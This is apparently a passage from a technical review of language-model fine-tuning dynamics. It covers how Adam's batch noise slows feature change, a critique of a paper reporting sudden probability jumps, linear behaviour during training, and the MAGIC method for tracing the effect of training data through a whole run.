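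They attribute the slow change to random differences between batches. Adam makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$. If successive updates point the same way, they move a parameter by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but if their signs are random, they move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for steady updates and $1/\eta^2$ for random ones. Dividing the learning rate by three should make a steady change take three times as many steps and a random one nine times as many.

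Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. The time to suppress the deleted rules scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time until the features changed scaled as $1/\eta^2$. The researchers then altered the loss so that it stopped lowering the probabilities of tokens that were already very unlikely. The features changed just as before, so continued pressure against the deleted rules was not the cause. Pulling the parameters back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the change in features without affecting how quickly the deleted rules were suppressed.

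An average gradient at the start is therefore of little use for predicting the slow change. One would also have to measure how much the gradients vary between batches and how the features respond once the parameters have changed a lot.

There is less evidence from ordinary language. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from the model's output well before step 100, but their measure of its French features changed only after about step 100. This gap was much shorter than in the artificial language, and they did only one fine-tuning run for each language. In code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they found a similar gap only in some cases. It is therefore too early to say how long the features last in large models.

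### Sudden jumps and nearly linear paths

Measurements from the first few steps couldn't predict the rest of a run if probabilities stayed still for a while and then jumped. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) report such jumps in SmolLM-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. They chose ten sentences whose correct last word has a close synonym (for example, "longing" and "yearning") and measured the model after each of 50 gradient steps.

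The two words were compared using a score that combines the model's probabilities with the similarity between its word vectors. With full fine-tuning, the score for "longing" hardly changed until step 9, when it rose by 33.7 times the average change per step. The largest change for "purpose", which has a less similar rival, was only 4.3 times the average. The score jumped sharply for nine of the ten sentences under full fine-tuning, but for none under LoRA. Results were similar for GPT-2-medium, but with Llama-3.2-1B the score jumped for all ten sentences under both methods.

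Their explanation is that the logits change smoothly and the softmax turns a small change in logits into a large change in probability. The reported numbers don't support this. At step 9, the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, while the gap between the two words' logits grew by only 0.009. For the probability to rise that much, the word's logit would have to rise by about 2.9 relative to its rivals' logits. A rise of 0.009 would increase the probability by about 0.2 percentage points.

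Part of the discrepancy may arise because the paper scales all the word vectors to the same length when it calculates the logit gap, so the result isn't the real difference between the logits. The real logits may therefore have jumped as well, which would contradict the explanation.

The reported score of 0.95 is also impossible under the paper's own definition. The vectors for "longing" and "yearning" have a cosine of 0.847, so with a probability of 0.95 on "longing", the score can't exceed about 0.30. Because of this discrepancy and because it uses only ten hand-picked sentences, the study is weak evidence for sudden jumps in fine-tuning.

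There is more support for gradual change in reinforcement learning, where Nguyen and colleagues found that a linear approximation often came close to the trained model. Huang and colleagues also mention earlier observations that behaviour changes roughly linearly during fine-tuning, which they consider consistent with their assumption that the kernel stays relatively stable.

These findings concern two kinds of linearity. If a model's outputs are linear in its parameters, a given parameter change always has the same effect on the outputs. If its behaviour is linear in time, each step changes the behaviour by the same amount, and one could extrapolate from the first few steps. The first kind doesn't imply the second, because the parameters may move quickly at first and slowly later. In the reinforcement learning runs by Cui and colleagues, for example, entropy fell much faster at the start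 than later.

A behaviour score can also look linear over part of a run. If the log-odds rise steadily, the factor $S(1-S)$ varies little between scores of 30% and 70%, so the score rises in an almost straight line over that range before it levels off.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Data attribution estimates how the final model would have differed if the training data had been different. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this for a particular finished run by calculating how each example's effect passes through all the later steps, a calculation that TracIn leaves out.

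They give each training example a weight that multiplies its loss. Every weight is 1 in the actual run, and setting a weight to 0 removes the example. For plain gradient descent, an output $f$ of the final model changes with the weight of example $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\eta \sum_{t} \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

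The sum covers the steps that use the example, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on that example. The matrices between the two gradients form the same kind of product as in the response coefficients. Su and Zhang estimate this product's effect in eight directions by replaying the run. MAGIC calculates the whole expression exactly by working backwards through the run. To predict the effect of removing several examples, MAGIC subtracts their rates from the original output.

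To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained the model and compared the predicted losses on test examples with the actual losses. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

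One such calculation takes about as much compute as the training run itself, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). It can estimate the effect of removing any set of training examples, but only on one output. Explaining the model's answers to 1,000 questions separately would therefore take roughly as much compute as 1,000 training runs.

The method also needs training to respond smoothly to the weights, so that doubling a small change in a weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, but they can often be modified to do so. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that prediction accuracy depends on the training recipe, and reports that a quantity in the calculation can become too large for the computer to represent over a full run. This can easily happen when many matrices are multiplied together. A displacement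 that grew by 5% at each step would be more than $10^{42}$ times larger after 2,000 steps, which is beyond the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers.

MAGIC can be accurate where the forecasts of forgetting failed partly because it predicts a much smaller change. The retrained models start from the same parameters, see the remaining 99% of the data in the same order, and usually stay close to the original run. Su and Zhang changed the order of all the batches, which moved the parameters far from the region they had tested. MAGIC also uses gradients from the entire finished run, which aren't available when a forecast is made at the start.

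How well early measurements predict a run also depends on the kind of change. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, every batch favoured the kept rules over the deleted ones, so later gradients pushed the model in the same direction as the first until its behaviour had changed. The facts that Su and Zhang protected were not in the new training data, so their margins changed only as a side effect of training on other facts, and such side effects can depend heavily on the order of the batches.

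MAGIC's scores describe a single run, and *MathaMAGICal* cautions that its rankings of training data may not hold for another seed. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several seeds to estimate what a training procedure does on average. Each seed requires a complete training run and a backward calculation, so a developer would have to train the model several times before predicting the next run.
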